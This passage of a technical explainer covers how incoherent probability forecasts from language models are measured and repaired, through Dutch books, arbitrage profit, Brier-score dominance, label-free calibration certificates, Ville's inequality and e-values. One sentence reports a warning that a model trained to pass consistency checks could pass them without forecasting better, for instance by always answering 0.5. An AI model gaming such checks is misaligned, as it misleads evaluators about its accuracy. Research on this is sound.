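**Joint events.** For each date, the researchers also showed GPT-OSS-120B both stocks at once and asked about all 16 combinations of their ranges. Adding these questions to those about each stock separately raised the mean profit by 0.0024. Some increase was expected because more events give the bettor more options, so the researchers compared sets of eight events that differed only in how tightly logic connected them. In the loosely connected sets, each joint event belonged to a different range of the first stock. In the tightly connected sets, all four joint events belonged to one range, so their prices had to add up to the price of that range. The tightly connected sets yielded 0.0010 more profit for two stocks and 0.0021 more in a similar experiment with two days, which shows that the model had difficulty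 with the connections themselves.

**Irrelevant notes.** Some prompts included a remark from the supposed user, such as that they had drunk coffee that morning or that their phone battery was at 70%. Most of the seven remarks increased incoherence, in the worst cases about tenfold. The most damaging were a remark expressing optimism about the stock and an admittedly uninformed guess that the probability was "around 70%". One likely reason is that the model shifts every answer towards a number in the prompt. If its prices for an event and its opposite both move towards 0.7, they add up to more than 1. A user's optimism might conceivably be evidence about the stock, but then the model should have adjusted all fourteen prices consistently.

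Relevant information did not reliably reduce incoherence either. Incoherence fell when the prompt stated how often past returns had landed in each range. It rose sharply when the prompt told the model to count those returns itself and then apply its judgment, or when it included a news headline about the company.

When GPT-OSS-120B forecast all 14 events in a single answer, its incoherence almost disappeared, and rounding could explain the rest. Asking about an event and its opposite together also reduced incoherence, but pairing less closely related events increased it. Averaging five answers to each question helped only modestly, because the model gave the same answer all five times to 95% of the questions. The contradictions therefore came mostly from stable differences between questions rather than noise.

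In *From Prompts to Posteriors*, Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) found the same contrast on questions about politics, technology and other subjects. They tested three rules: equivalent events have the same price, the prices of a complete set of alternatives add up to 1, and an event never costs more than another event that includes it. In separate chats, more than half of the scenarios allowed a Dutch book for almost every combination of model and rule. Within one dialogue, the share fell to 10% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and to one scenario in 30 for Gemma 4 31B. Filbry and colleagues conclude that the models can apply the elementary rules of probability but have no lasting representation shared between conversations.

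When a model makes all its forecasts in a single prompt, it can see the numbers together, so the test mainly measures whether it can make them consistent. Asking for each forecast in a separate session tests whether they are consistent when the model can't see the others, which matters more to people who ask one question at a time.

### Prices that move as the bettor trades

Capping the stake is one way to keep the profit finite. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) instead lets the price move against the bettor. It treats the forecaster as a logarithmic market maker, an automated trader that raises the price of a ticket as people buy and lowers it as they sell. A bettor who moves the price from p to p′ gains log p′ − log p if the event happens and log(1 − p′) − log(1 − p) if it doesn't. The paper's measure is the largest total gain the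 bettor can guarantee by moving the prices of several related events.

For an event and its negation, the answer is a short formula. Let a be the price of the event and c the price that its negation implies for it, which is 1 minus the price of the negation. The bettor moves both to a common value p and gains log(p²/(ac)) if the event happens and log((1 − p)²/((1 − a)(1 − c))) if it doesn't. Raising p increases the first gain and reduces the second, so the guaranteed profit is highest where the two are equal. Solving for p and substituting gives

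profit = −2 log(√(ac) + √((1 − a)(1 − c))).

The table applies both measures to four pairs of prices.

| Price of the event | Price of its negation | Profit per unit of stake at fixed prices | Profit against the logarithmic market maker |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.005 | 0.0001 |
| 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.010 |
| 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.041 |
| 0.89 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.057 |

A contradiction ten times as large produces roughly a hundred times the logarithmic profit, so small discrepancies count for little. A gap of the same size produces more logarithmic profit near 0 and 1. In the last row, one answer gives the event an 11% chance of failing and the other implies a 1% chance. At fixed prices, this contradiction yields no more profit than the one between 0.50 and 0.60, but the two answers disagree much more about how rare a failure is.

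Paleka and colleagues count a set of answers as a failure if the profit is at least 0.01. They chose this threshold by hand to match a forecaster who gives two rival parties a combined 110% chance of winning an election. Some tolerance is sensible, because a forecaster that gives 48% on one run and 50% on the next is not worthless. But a lot of inconsistency also falls below the threshold. A pair of prices near 0.5 whose arbitrage profit equals GPT-OSS-120B's mean of 0.0021 would pass easily, because its logarithmic profit would be only about 0.00002.

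### Ten checks and their link to accuracy in 2024

The linear program searches for every contradiction in a fixed set of prices. Paleka and colleagues instead wrote ten rules and had GPT-4o generate related questions to test each one. In the table, p(B given A) is the price of a bet on B that is called off if A doesn't happen. The last two columns give the correlation between forecasters' average violation of a rule and their Brier scores. A positive number means less coherent forecasters tended to be less accurate.

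| Check | Rule | Forecasting-site questions | News questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | p(A) + p(not A) = 1 | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| Paraphrase | p(A) = p(B) if B rewords A | 0.57 | 0.13 |
| Consequence | p(A) ≤ p(B) if A implies B | 0.51 | 0.21 |
| And-or | p(A) + p(B) = p(A or B) + p(A and B) | 0.20 | 0.02 |
| And | p(A and B) is at most the lower of p(A) and p(B), and at least p(A) + p(B) − 1 | 0.68 | 0.54 |
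| Or | p(A or B) is at least the higher of p(A) and p(B), and at most p(A) + p(B) | 0.14 | −0.24 |
| But | p(A or B) = p(A) + p(B but not A) | 0.20 | 0.63 |
| Conditional | p(A) × p(B given A) = p(A and B) | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| Double conditional | p(A) × p(B given A) × p(C given A and B) = p(A and B and C) | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| Expected evidence | p(A) = p(A given B) × p(B) + p(A given not B) × (1 − p(B)) | 0.20 | −0.11 |
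| All ten | | 0.62 | 0.49 |

These figures describe 2024 models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3.1 and the o1 series, on questions that resolved between May and August of that year. They are now mainly of historical interest. OpenAI's o1-mini, then among the best reasoning models, failed more than half of the negation checks.

The conditional checks predicted accuracy best. The simple negation check correlated positively with accuracy on one set of questions and negatively on the other. Each correlation is based on only about a dozen forecasters, so many of these differences could be chance.

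General ability explains part of the link. Paleka and colleagues found that error rates on MMLU, a broad exam for language models, also correlated with the Brier scores, at 0.55 and 0.38. The combined coherence measure correlated only slightly more strongly. The researchers left out forecasters with Brier scores worse than 0.25, the score for always answering 0.5, because including them would have inflated the correlation.

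### Repairing the contradictions

The bettor's best trades also yield corrected prices, at which the bettor stops trading. Paleka and colleagues used this to build ArbitrageForecaster. It takes a question, generates related ones, gets a price for each from an ordinary model, and returns the corrected price of the original question.

This doesn't make the forecasts fully coherent, because the system corrects each one by comparing it with forecasts for different questions. Suppose a model gives 0.5 for a question, 0.6 for a paraphrase of it and 0.7 for a paraphrase of the paraphrase. The system corrects the first forecast to about 0.55 by comparing it with the second, and the second to about 0.65 by comparing it with the third, so the two still disagree. Repeating the correction reduces the disagreement but soon becomes expensive. The researchers estimated that four rounds with all ten checks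 would have cost about $2,500 per question even with the cheap GPT-4o-mini, so they tested only a few combinations. The table gives average logarithmic profits after four rounds on the news questions.

| Checks used for the repair | Negation | And | Conditional | All ten | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.036 | 0.006 | 0.062 | 0.030 | 0.185 |
| Negation | 0.004 | 0.035 | 0.131 | 0.046 | 0.201 |
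| Paraphrase | 0.024 | 0.004 | 0.071 | 0.026 | 0.175 |
| Negation and paraphrase | 0.003 | 0.012 | 0.077 | 0.031 | 0.202 |
| Expected evidence | 0.025 | 0.001 | 0.040 | 0.017 | 0.173 |

Repairs based on negation cut violations of the negation rule to about a ninth, but they increased violations of several other rules and made the forecasts less accurate. Repairs based on paraphrases or expected evidence slightly improved the Brier score. Paleka and colleagues saw no reliable improvement in accuracy or on checks not used for the repair. They warn that a model trained to pass such checks could learn to pass them without forecasting any better. For example, a model that always answers 0.5 passes the negation, paraphrase and expected-evidence checks.

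The opposite approach, training a model on the outcomes of forecasts, looks more promising. Andrews cites a 2025 study by Chandak and colleagues in which such training also reduced a model's violations on these checks, although it did not target coherence.

### The objection that nobody loses any money

A language model has not offered to trade at its prices and has no money to lose, so why does it matter if its probabilities are incoherent?

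An evaluator can compute the profit without the model's consent, but that doesn't show that the profit matters. Andrews notes that some researchers doubt whether standards of rational choice suit language models at all. He also questions whether a model's answers in different assigned roles should agree, and recommends testing coherence within one role.

A better answer looks at accuracy instead of betting. With prices of 0.6 for rain and 0.6 for no rain, one squared error is 0.16 and the other is 0.36, so the total is 0.52 whether or not it rains. Prices of 0.5 and 0.5 would have produced a total of 0.50 either way, so the incoherent forecaster could have been more accurate without knowing anything more about the weather.

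For every incoherent forecast, there is a coherent one with a better total Brier score in every possible world. De Finetti discovered this, and Predd, Osherson and colleagues (2007) proved it for a broad class of scoring rules in *Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules*. No forecast scores better than a coherent one in every possible world.

The proof for the Brier score is geometric. A list of n prices can be treated as a point p in n-dimensional space. Each possible world is a point w, whose coordinates are 1 for the events that happen and 0 for the rest. The coherent forecasts are the weighted averages of these worlds, and they form a convex region. The total squared error in world w is the squared distance from p to w.

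Now let q be the coherent forecast nearest to p. Seen from q, the directions towards p and towards any world w must be at least 90 degrees apart. Otherwise, a small step from q towards w would stay inside the region and come closer to p, and q would not be the nearest point. By the law of cosines,

|p − w|² ≥ |p − q|² + |q − w|².

Moving from p to q therefore reduces the total squared error in every world by at least |p − q|², the squared distance moved.

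Predd and colleagues use the example of prices of 0.95 for an event and 0.55 for a broader event that includes it. A forecaster might give these prices to a team winning a tournament and to the same team reaching the final. The nearest coherent forecast is 0.75 for both, and the squared distance is 0.2² + 0.2² = 0.08.

| What happens | Total squared error at 0.95 and 0.55 | Total squared error at 0.75 and 0.75 | Improvement |
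|---|---|---|---|
| The team wins the tournament | 0.205 | 0.125 | 0.08 |
| The team loses the final | 1.105 | 0.625 | 0.48 |
| The team doesn't reach the final | 1.205 | 1.125 | 0.08 |

Paleka and colleagues' measure already uses the same idea. The bettor's gain from moving a price equals the improvement in the logarithmic score, a common alternative to the Brier score. Their "arbitrage profit" is therefore also the largest improvement in accuracy that a correction can guarantee, so a reader who rejects the betting interpretation can still use the measure.

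### Limits of the accuracy argument

The guarantee covers the total over all the events, not each event separately. If it rains, correcting the prices of rain and no rain from 0.6 each to 0.5 each raises the squared error for rain from 0.16 to 0.25. The total still improves because the error for no rain falls by more. Someone who had asked only about rain would have been better off with the original answer.

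ArbitrageForecaster could lose accuracy in this way without contradicting the theorem, because it returned only the corrected price of the original question. If GPT-4o-mini handled negated questions worse than the originals, which seems likely, the correction would have mixed good prices with bad ones. The negated questions would have gained more accuracy than the originals lost, but the published Brier scores don't include that gain.

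The Brier guarantee also requires the "nearest" coherent forecast to be the one with the smallest sum of squared price changes, whereas the linear program limits the largest change to any one price. If the forecast includes an unrelated event priced at 0.5 alongside the two rain prices, the linear program could change the rain prices to 0.5 each and the unrelated price to 0.6. No coherent forecast is closer by its standard, because no price has moved by more than 0.1. But if the unrelated event doesn't happen, its squared error rises by 0.11, while the total squared error on the rain forecasts falls by only 0.02.

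Dragonevskiy points out that the geometric argument works for any closed convex region that contains all the possible worlds, so an evaluator can enforce only some of the rules of coherence and still reduce the total squared error in every world. The correction must cover all the prices involved and move them to the nearest point that satisfies those rules. The list of worlds must also be complete, so the guarantee fails if the list treats two questions as opposites when both can resolve "no".

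Predd and colleagues also assume that the scoring rule is continuous and proper. A rule is proper if forecasters minimise their expected penalty only by stating the probability they actually hold. Absolute error is not proper, because a forecaster who believes 0.6 expects an error of 0.48 from saying 0.6 and 0.47 from saying 0.65. Under absolute error, the rain prices of 0.6 and 0.6 have a total error of 1 whether or not it rains, and correcting them to 0.5 and 0.5 leaves that total unchanged. *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Domination Results for Proper Scoring Rules* (2021) studies exactly which rules support the argument. *Dominating countably many forecasts* (Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane, 2014) deals with infinitely many forecasts, which no actual test of a language model involves.

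The guaranteed improvement can also be tiny. If the arbitrage profit on n events is d, the squared distance to the nearest coherent forecast is between d² and nd². The Brier score averages over the events, so its guaranteed improvement is between d²/n and d². For fourteen events and a profit of 0.2, close to Mistral Small 3.2's mean, this is between 0.003 and 0.04, which is large enough to matter when the most and least accurate models differ by 0.019. For a profit of 0.002, close to GPT-OSS-120B's mean, it is at most 0.000004. Contradictions this small are hardly worth correcting for accuracy, though they may still be a symptom of another problem.

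Finally, the theorem guarantees that some coherent forecast beats an incoherent one in every world, but other coherent forecasts can do worse. For example, prices of 0.1 for rain and 0.9 for no rain are coherent. If it rains, their total squared error is 1.62, about three times that of the incoherent prices 0.6 and 0.6.

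## What contradictory answers prove about calibration

A Dutch book shows that a forecaster's prices contradict one another, but people who rely on the forecasts usually care more about calibration. Checking calibration directly requires outcomes, which may arrive late or never. Kato (2026), in *Sharp and Stable Label-Free Calibration Certificates from Logical Coherence*, uses the contradictions alone to derive a lower bound on calibration error, which Kato calls a certificate and which holds whatever the outcomes are.

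Calibration error here means the average absolute gap between a price and how often the events given that price occurred, whereas the Brier score identity uses squared gaps. If the evaluator asks several questions about each item, the error is a weighted average over the questions.

### Average prices that cannot all be right

A calibrated forecaster's average price for a question equals the frequency of the event. The frequencies of a complete set of exclusive alternatives add up to 1, so a calibrated forecaster's average prices for them must also add up to 1. In the audit by Li and colleagues, Jev's prices for three exclusive labels added up to 1.14 on average. The gaps between its average prices and the true frequencies must therefore total at least 0.14, or about 0.047 per question. We can calculate this minimum without knowing any of the correct labels.

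The same reasoning applies to two forecasters of one event. Kong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration without Ground Truth*, imagine one who gives an investment a 10% chance of doubling half the time and a 70% chance the other half, and another who always says 50%. The first forecaster's prices average 40%, so the two can't both be calibrated. A bettor who always buys a ticket from the first and sells one to the second gains 0.40 half the time and loses 0.20 the other half. The payouts cancel, so the average gain is 0.10 whether or not the investment doubles.

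Contradictory answers don't show which forecaster is wrong. Kong and colleagues settle this by assuming that one of them is calibrated. If the constant 50% is right, raising the other forecaster's probabilities to 20% and 80% improves its expected Brier score by 0.01. They applied this idea to chat models, treating each model's base version, from before chat training, as the calibrated forecaster. On MMLU-Redux, a multiple-choice exam, the correction cut the estimated calibration error of Qwen3-8B's chat version from 0.127 to 0.035 without using any correct answers.

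Kato proves that related questions have the same limitation. Suppose a forecaster's prices for an event and its opposite both average 0.8. The calibration error, averaged over the two questions, is at least 0.3. But if the event happens 80% of the time, all the error is in the question about its opposite, which is off by 0.6. If the event happens 20% of the time, all the error is in the question about the event. A single question about an uncertain event can never produce a positive certificate, because the outcomes might match its prices perfectly.

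### Contradictory but calibrated, coherent but miscalibrated

Suppose, as in Foster and Hart's example, that it rains every other day. A forecaster prices rain at 1 on rainy days and 0 on dry days, but always prices no rain at 0.5. Each set of answers is perfectly calibrated, yet the two prices add up to 1.5 on rainy days and 0.5 on dry days. A bettor who sells tickets on both outcomes on rainy days and buys both on dry days gains 0.5 every day without risk.

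The forecaster knew the weather but used this knowledge for only one of the questions. It can still be calibrated, because calibration pools all the days with the same price. TypeSafe described Jev as calibrated and advised users not to expect its answers to separate questions to add up. Kato points out that these two statements need not conflict.

Conversely, a model can be coherent but miscalibrated, like the one that always answers 0.5. This failure is no easier to see when the prices vary. Suppose a forecaster prices rain at 0.3 and no rain at 0.7 on half of the days, and reverses the prices on the others, while the chance of rain is always 50%. Each pair of prices is coherent because it adds up to 1, but every price is off by 0.2.

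No method that looks only at the answers can detect either of these coherent forecasters. A certificate of zero therefore leaves open whether a forecaster is calibrated, while a positive certificate proves that it is not.

### What the bettor may look at

Between these extremes, the size of the certificate depends on the information the bettor is allowed to use. Kato shows this with an event A and its opposite, where four combinations of prices occur equally often. The bettor may trade up to half a ticket on each question, and the evaluator counts the profit under the less favourable outcome.

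| Price of A | Price of not A | Profit if each stake depends only on its own price | Profit if stakes depend on both prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/4 |
| 1 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/4 |
| 0 | 3/4 | 1/8 | 1/8 |
| 1 | 1/4 | 1/8 | 1/8 |
| Average | | 1/16 | 3/16 |

Both prices average 1/2, and these averages are coherent, so a bettor who must place the same bets every time cannot guarantee a profit and the certificate is 0.

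A bettor who may react to each question's own price does better. This bettor buys A at 0 and sells it at 1, and buys "not A" at 3/4, sells it at 1/4, and doesn't trade it at 1/2. In the third row, buying half a ticket on each outcome costs 3/8 and pays 1/2, for a profit of 1/8. In the fourth row, selling half a ticket on each brings in 5/8 and costs 1/2, which is also a profit of 1/8. In the first two rows, the bettor makes no profit in the worst outcome. Trading "not A" at 1/2 wouldn't help, because the bettor would need to buy in the first row and sell in the second, and the price is the same in both.

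The average of 1/16 is a lower bound on the calibration error. Tickets bought or sold at a given price earn, on average, at most the gap between that price and the frequency of the event. So if a bettor's stakes depend only on each question's own price, the profit on the actual outcomes can't exceed the calibration error. The worst-case profit is never higher than the actual profit, so it can't exceed the calibration error either.

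No larger bound is possible. Suppose that A happens exactly when its price is 1. The prices of A then have no error, while "not A" happens half of the time at a price of 1/2, always at 3/4 and never at 1/4. The prices of "not A" are off by 1/4 in two of the four rows, so their average error is 1/8. Averaging this with the zero error for A gives 1/16. Kato proves that the largest bound always equals the smallest possible error if the prices take finitely many values. The proof uses linear programming duality, which is also used to find the best Dutch book.

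A bettor who sees both prices can exploit every contradiction and earns 3/16. But this profit bounds the error under a stricter standard, which compares each price with the frequency on occasions with the same pair of prices. The forecaster in the rain example fails that standard because it never rains on days when the forecaster prices rain at 0 and no rain at 0.5.

The distance from the prices to the nearest coherent ones, measured as the mean change per price, is also 3/16. An evaluator who reported this distance as the calibration error would claim three times as much error as the answers prove. In the rain example, the distance is 1/4 and the calibration error is 0. Likewise, in the stock forecasts that Andrews and Sarkar collected, even the high arbitrage profit against Mistral Small 3.2 doesn't by itself prove that its prices are miscalibrated in the ordinary sense.

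### Why the exact bound can jump

In the rain example, the certificate is 0 because "no rain" costs 0.5 every day. Suppose it instead costs 0.499 on dry days and 0.501 on rainy days. The bettor can tell the days apart from this price alone, so it buys at 0.499 and sells at 0.501. By trading half a ticket on each question, it is guaranteed 0.2505 a day. Changing one price by 0.001 therefore raises the certificate from 0 to above 1/4, and rounding the prices to two decimals would bring it back to 0.

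Measures that use outcomes have the same weakness. Gopalan and Hu (2025), in *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability*, describe a forecaster who answers 1/2 in two equally common cases, one in which the event always happens and one in which it never does. The calibration error is 0, but moving the two answers slightly apart raises it to almost 1/2. Sorting the answers into equal bins doesn't solve the problem, because the error is then 0 or almost 1/2 depending on whether the number of bins is odd or even.

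One remedy is to limit how sharply the stake can change with the price. With Kato's limit set at 4, a price change of 0.25 can take the bettor from no stake to the maximum, but a change of 0.002 can alter the stake by only 0.8% of the maximum. In the altered rain example, the guaranteed profit falls from 0.2505 to about 0.001. The bettor in the four-row example keeps the full 1/16, because that bettor's stakes never change faster than the limit allows.

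If the limit is H and the prices move by d on average, the certificate moves by at most (1 + H)d. Rounding to two decimals moves each price by at most 0.005, so with a limit of 4 it changes the certificate by at most 0.025.

Kato proves that no bound that changes smoothly with the prices can guarantee even a fixed fraction of the exact bound. But with any stake limit above zero, the stable bound is positive whenever the exact bound is. Limiting the stakes can therefore make a proof of miscalibration much weaker, so more data is needed, but with unlimited data the stable bound still detects any miscalibration that the exact bound would.

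### Seven certificates from real systems

Kato tested four systems: Jev, the open-weight decision model Eikos-4B, its base model Qwen3.5-4B, and a text classifier built on DeBERTa. The systems sorted news articles from AG News into four topics and encyclopedia entries from DBpedia-14 into fourteen categories. They gave each article twelve prices: four from a multiple-choice question, four from asking whether the article was about each topic, and four from asking whether its topic was something other than each one. They gave each encyclopedia entry 47 prices, including some for groups of categories.

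After a pilot on 200 items per data set, Kato registered the settings and collected fresh answers on up to 10,000 items per system. The bettor learned from past prices and had to fix its stakes before seeing the next item. Kato then used a second layer of betting to turn the profits into a certificate. For example, to test the claim that the best guaranteed profit is at most 0.03 per item, a bettor starts with a capital of 1, gains when an item yields more than 0.03, and loses when it yields less. If the claim is true, the capital has at most a 1 in 140 chance of ever reaching 140, by Ville's inequality. Reaching 140 therefore counts as refuting the claim, and the certificate is the largest value refuted this way. With seven certificates, the chance that any is too high is at most 5%.

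The table compares the certificates with estimates of the calibration error that Kato later made from the correct labels.

| System | Certificate, AG News | Estimate with labels | Certificate, DBpedia-14 | Estimate with labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jev | 0.029 | 0.059 | not collected | – |
| Eikos-4B | 0.095 | 0.128 | 0.054 | 0.095 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 0.185 | 0.217 | 0.194 | 0.215 |
| DeBERTa | 0.070 | 0.121 | 0.032 | 0.050 |

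All seven certificates were positive, and the first evidence came after only 170 to 1,580 items. The certificates recovered about half to nine tenths of the estimated error. Kato didn't collect the main data for Jev on DBpedia-14 because its effect in the pilot, 0.0128, fell just short of the preset threshold of 0.013. Its missing entry in the table is not evidence that Jev is calibrated on that dataset.

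A much simpler audit would have done nearly as well. Kato restricted the bettor to stakes that do not depend on the prices, which tests only the averages. The resulting bound was higher than the certificate in five of the seven cases, equal in one, and lower only for DeBERTa on AG News (0.061 compared with 0.070). Most of the miscalibration that the certificates found was therefore visible in the average prices.

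The exact bound, by contrast, was unreliable when Kato calculated it directly from the samples. Almost every DeBERTa price was unique, so each price identified its item, and the calculation counted every contradiction as miscalibration. On DBpedia-14 the resulting bound was 0.052, slightly more than the error estimated from the labels.

### Assumptions and blind spots

The guarantee requires the items to be independent draws from one unchanging population. This is plausible for a shuffled collection of news articles but less so for forecasts of real events. Andrews and Sarkar's 100 stock-days, for example, include pairs of stocks on the same date, whose returns are probably related. Even if the stock-days were independent, 100 is fewer than Kato's quickest certificate needed.

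The evaluator must also enter the right logical relations. Suppose every item is an A, a B or a C, and a forecaster correctly prices A and B at 0.3 each. An evaluator who forgets C expects these prices to add up to 1 and concludes that they are off by 0.2 on average. Kato simulated this mistake and obtained a false certificate of 0.2 against a calibrated and coherent forecaster. Leaving out a true relation is safer, since it can only lower the certificate. An evaluator who doubts that two questions are exact opposites should therefore drop the relation.

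Certificates are also poorly suited to monitoring a forecaster over time. In another simulation, Kato changed how the outcomes depended on the prices but kept the prices the same. The true calibration error went from 0.31 to 0.25 and then to 0.45, but the certificate did not respond to these changes. Because the true error can lie anywhere above the bound, a rising certificate doesn't prove that calibration is getting worse, and certificates can't rank two models.

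Making a forecaster's prices coherent before the audit can remove the evidence of miscalibration. Suppose a forecaster prices three exclusive labels at 0.6, 0.6 and 0.1, and their true frequencies are 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2. The nearest coherent prices by squared distance are 0.5, 0.5 and 0. This correction improves the Brier score, as the accuracy theorem guarantees. But the average absolute gap between price and frequency rises from 0.167 to 0.2, while the certificate falls from 0.1 to 0. An evaluator should therefore compute certificates from the model's original prices.

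## Betting against outcomes with limited capital

Coherent prices offer no guaranteed profit, so a bettor trying to show the prices are wrong must wait for outcomes and risk losing money. A large gain is evidence against the prices if the bettor could have lost only a little. In *The diachronic Bayesian*, Vovk (2024) judges whether forecasts agree with reality by the absence of such gains.

### The game, round by round

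In each round, the forecaster states a price p and the bettor stakes s tickets, where s is negative for sales, as before. The bettor's capital then changes by s(y − p), where the outcome y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. The bettor may use the price and everything that happened in earlier rounds, but must stake before seeing the outcome.

The bettor starts with a capital of 1 and cannot go into debt, which limits each stake. A buyer loses p per ticket if the event fails to happen, so a bettor with capital K can buy at most K/p tickets. A seller loses 1 − p per ticket if the event happens, so the same bettor can sell at most K/(1 − p). At a price of 0.8, a bettor with a capital of 1 can buy 1.25 tickets or sell 5. The game assumes that each question resolves before the next bet, and questions that are open at the same time need extra care.

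There is another way to describe the same bets. The bettor names a rival probability q and stakes

s = K(q − p) / (p(1 − p)).

If a forecaster gives an event probability p and a bettor gives it probability q, the bettor can choose a stake that multiplies their capital by q/p if the event happens and by (1 − q)/(1 − p) if it doesn't. Every stake the bettor's capital can cover corresponds to exactly one q between 0 and 1. Glenn Shafer points out in *The Language of Betting as a Strategy for Statistical and Scientific Communication* (2019) that even a bettor who stakes on a whim therefore implies a rival forecast. After many rounds, the bettor's capital has been multiplied by the probability that the rival forecasts gave to the actual outcomes, divided by the probability that the forecaster gave to them. Statisticians call this factor a likelihood ratio.

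A single question can settle the test if its price is exactly 0 or 1. Tickets priced at 0 cost nothing, so the bettor can safely buy any number of them, and if they pay out, the bettor's capital can be as large as the bettor likes. An evaluator who wants to prevent this can decide beforehand to replace 0 with 0.01 and 1 with 0.99, for example, and the test then applies to the altered prices.

### Why unlimited credit proves nothing

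Suppose a flawless forecaster prices a series of events at 0.5, and a bettor with unlimited credit spends 1 on tickets for the first event, then doubles the stake after every loss. The first win recovers all the losses and adds 1. The bettor finishes 1 ahead within ten rounds unless ten events in a row fail to happen, which has a probability of 1/1,024. Repeating this 19 times will almost certainly turn 1 into 20, even though the prices contain no error.

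The problem with this strategy is that it can leave the bettor in debt. Ten losses in a row cost 1,023, and the tiny chance of this exactly balances the likely gain of 1. A fixed credit limit would be harmless if the evaluator counted it as money at risk. Shafer and Vovk (2001) note in *The Bounded Strong Law of Large Numbers*, a chapter of *Probability and Finance*, that letting a bettor borrow up to β amounts to raising the initial capital from 1 to 1 + β. A bettor who risks 1,023 and wins 1 has multiplied the money at risk by only 1.001.

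### Ville's inequality

A forecast is right if it equals the event's probability given everything known when the bettor places the bet. If all the forecasts are right, a bettor who starts with 1 unit of capital and never goes into debt has at most a 1/c chance of ever reaching c units.

1. *One bet is fair.* The bettor gains s(1 − p) with probability p and loses sp with probability 1 − p. The average gain is ps(1 − p) − (1 − p)sp = 0.
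2. *A series of bets is fair.* The average capital after each round equals the capital before it, so the average after N rounds is still 1, however the bettor varies the stakes.
3. *Stopping doesn't help.* Suppose the bettor stops on reaching c. Stopping just means staking 0 in every later round, which the rules permit, so the average after N rounds is still 1.
4. *The average limits the probability.* Let r be the probability of reaching c within N rounds. The bettor then finishes with at least c, and otherwise finishes with at least 0. The average is therefore at least cr. Since it is also 1, r is at most 1/c.
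5. *The deadline doesn't matter.* The bound is the same for every N, so it also covers the chance of ever reaching c.

The doubling strategy fails at step 4 because its final capital can be far below 0. The proof does not require the events to be independent or similar, or the forecaster to follow a fixed method.

Ville also proved a converse, described in *From Cournot's Principle to Market Efficiency* (Shafer, 2006). If the prices come from a known probability distribution that gives some pattern of outcomes a probability of at most 1/c, a bettor has a strategy that turns a starting capital of 1 into at least c whenever that pattern occurs. For example, five events priced at 0.5 all happen with probability 1/32. A bettor who starts with 1 and stakes everything on each event in turn finishes with 32 if all five happen and 0 otherwise. An ordinary statistical test with a 5% false alarm rate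 is likewise a bet that turns 1 into either 20 or 0.

### From unlimited gains to a threshold

Vovk dismisses the infinite version of the standard as inapplicable in practice because nobody can observe an infinite gain. The usual finite rule is to choose an acceptable false alarm rate α and reject the forecaster when the bettor's capital reaches 1/α, which is 20 for α = 5%. *CELEUS* (2026), a method for evaluating language models, uses this rule to test claims about a model's average error.

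The evaluator can check the capital after every question, because Ville's inequality bounds the chance of ever reaching 20. The evaluator can also stop early because the result looks clear or the budget has run out, or add questions because the result is promising. If the capital reaches 20 and then falls to 8, the rejection still stands, provided the evaluator fixed the threshold beforehand.

Ordinary p-values don't allow this freedom. A p-value is the probability, if the forecasts are right, of a result at least as extreme as the observed one. Suppose a forecaster correctly prices every event at 0.5, but an evaluator suspects that the prices are too low. The p-value is then the probability of at least the observed number of successes. If the evaluator fixes the number of questions in advance, the p-value will be 5% or lower at most 5% of the time. But an evaluator who recalculates it after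 every question, and stops once it reaches 5% or lower, has a 5.1% chance of wrongly rejecting the forecaster by the eighth question and a 9.9% chance by the eighteenth. This chance approaches 100% as the number of questions grows.

### E-values

The bettor's final capital is an e-value, which Ramdas and Wang (2025) define in *Hypothesis Testing with E-values* as a nonnegative statistic whose average is at most 1 if the hypothesis being tested is true. Large e-values are evidence against the hypothesis, as are small p-values.

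E-values from successive batches of questions can be multiplied, even if the first result influenced the decision to collect more, because a bettor can carry capital over from one batch to the next. Chugg, Ramdas and Grünwald (2026), in *E-values as statistical evidence*, show why p-values have trouble with this. Suppose a trial of 50 patients gives a p-value of 0.1, and an encouraged manager pays for 30 more. Recalculating the p-value for all 80 patients gives a wrong answer, because the researchers would not have continued after every possible first result. Even if the manager changes course and the trial stops at 50, the original p-value is no longer valid, because a different result would have led to a larger trial.

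The reciprocal of an e-value is a valid p-value, so a capital of 20 corresponds to a p-value of 0.05 or less. The converse doesn't hold. If the p-value is 0.05, a bettor could have multiplied the capital by 20, but only by knowing the result beforehand and choosing the bet to match. To convert a p-value fairly, one has to shrink its reciprocal until its average under the hypothesis is 1, and there are infinitely many ways to do so. Shafer suggests 1/√p − 1 because it is easy to remember. Greenland (2021), in *There are natural scores*, a comment on Shafer's proposal, finds this choice "most unnatural" and prefers −ln p, which measures information. (In both formulas, p is the p-value.)

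| p-value | Reciprocal | Shafer's conversion | Greenland's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 20 | 3.5 | 3.0 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 9.0 | 4.6 |
| 0.001 | 1,000 | 30.6 | 6.9 |

Under either conversion, a p-value at the conventional 5% threshold is weak evidence. Chugg and colleagues advise designing the bet directly, because converted p-values usually grow slowly when the hypothesis is false.

An e-value also depends on the rival probability the bettor staked on. Suppose a forecaster prices ten events at 0.8 and five happen. The probability of five or fewer is 3.3%, so an ordinary test rejects the forecaster. A bettor who staked on a rival probability of 0.5 would get an e-value of 9.3, but one who staked on 0.2 would get exactly 1, because five successes in ten are equally probable at 0.2 and at 0.8.

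Weather researchers have compared e-values with conventional tests. In simulations, Arnold, Henzi and Ziegel (2021), in *Sequentially valid tests for forecast calibration*, found that their e-value tests were competitive at detecting miscalibration. Henzi and Ziegel (2021), in *Valid sequential inference on probability forecast performance*, used e-values to compare rival rain forecasts and reached the same conclusions as the best existing tests. In these cases, the e-value tests lost little by allowing researchers to stop at any time.

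### How many questions it takes to expose an error

Suppose a model prices every event in a series at 0.8, but the events happen 70% of the time. A bettor who knows this bets using a probability of 0.7, selling 0.625 tickets per unit of capital. The bet multiplies the capital by 0.7/0.8 = 0.875 when the event happens and by 0.3/0.2 = 1.5 when it doesn't.

Because the factors multiply, their logarithms add up. The average gain in log capital per question is

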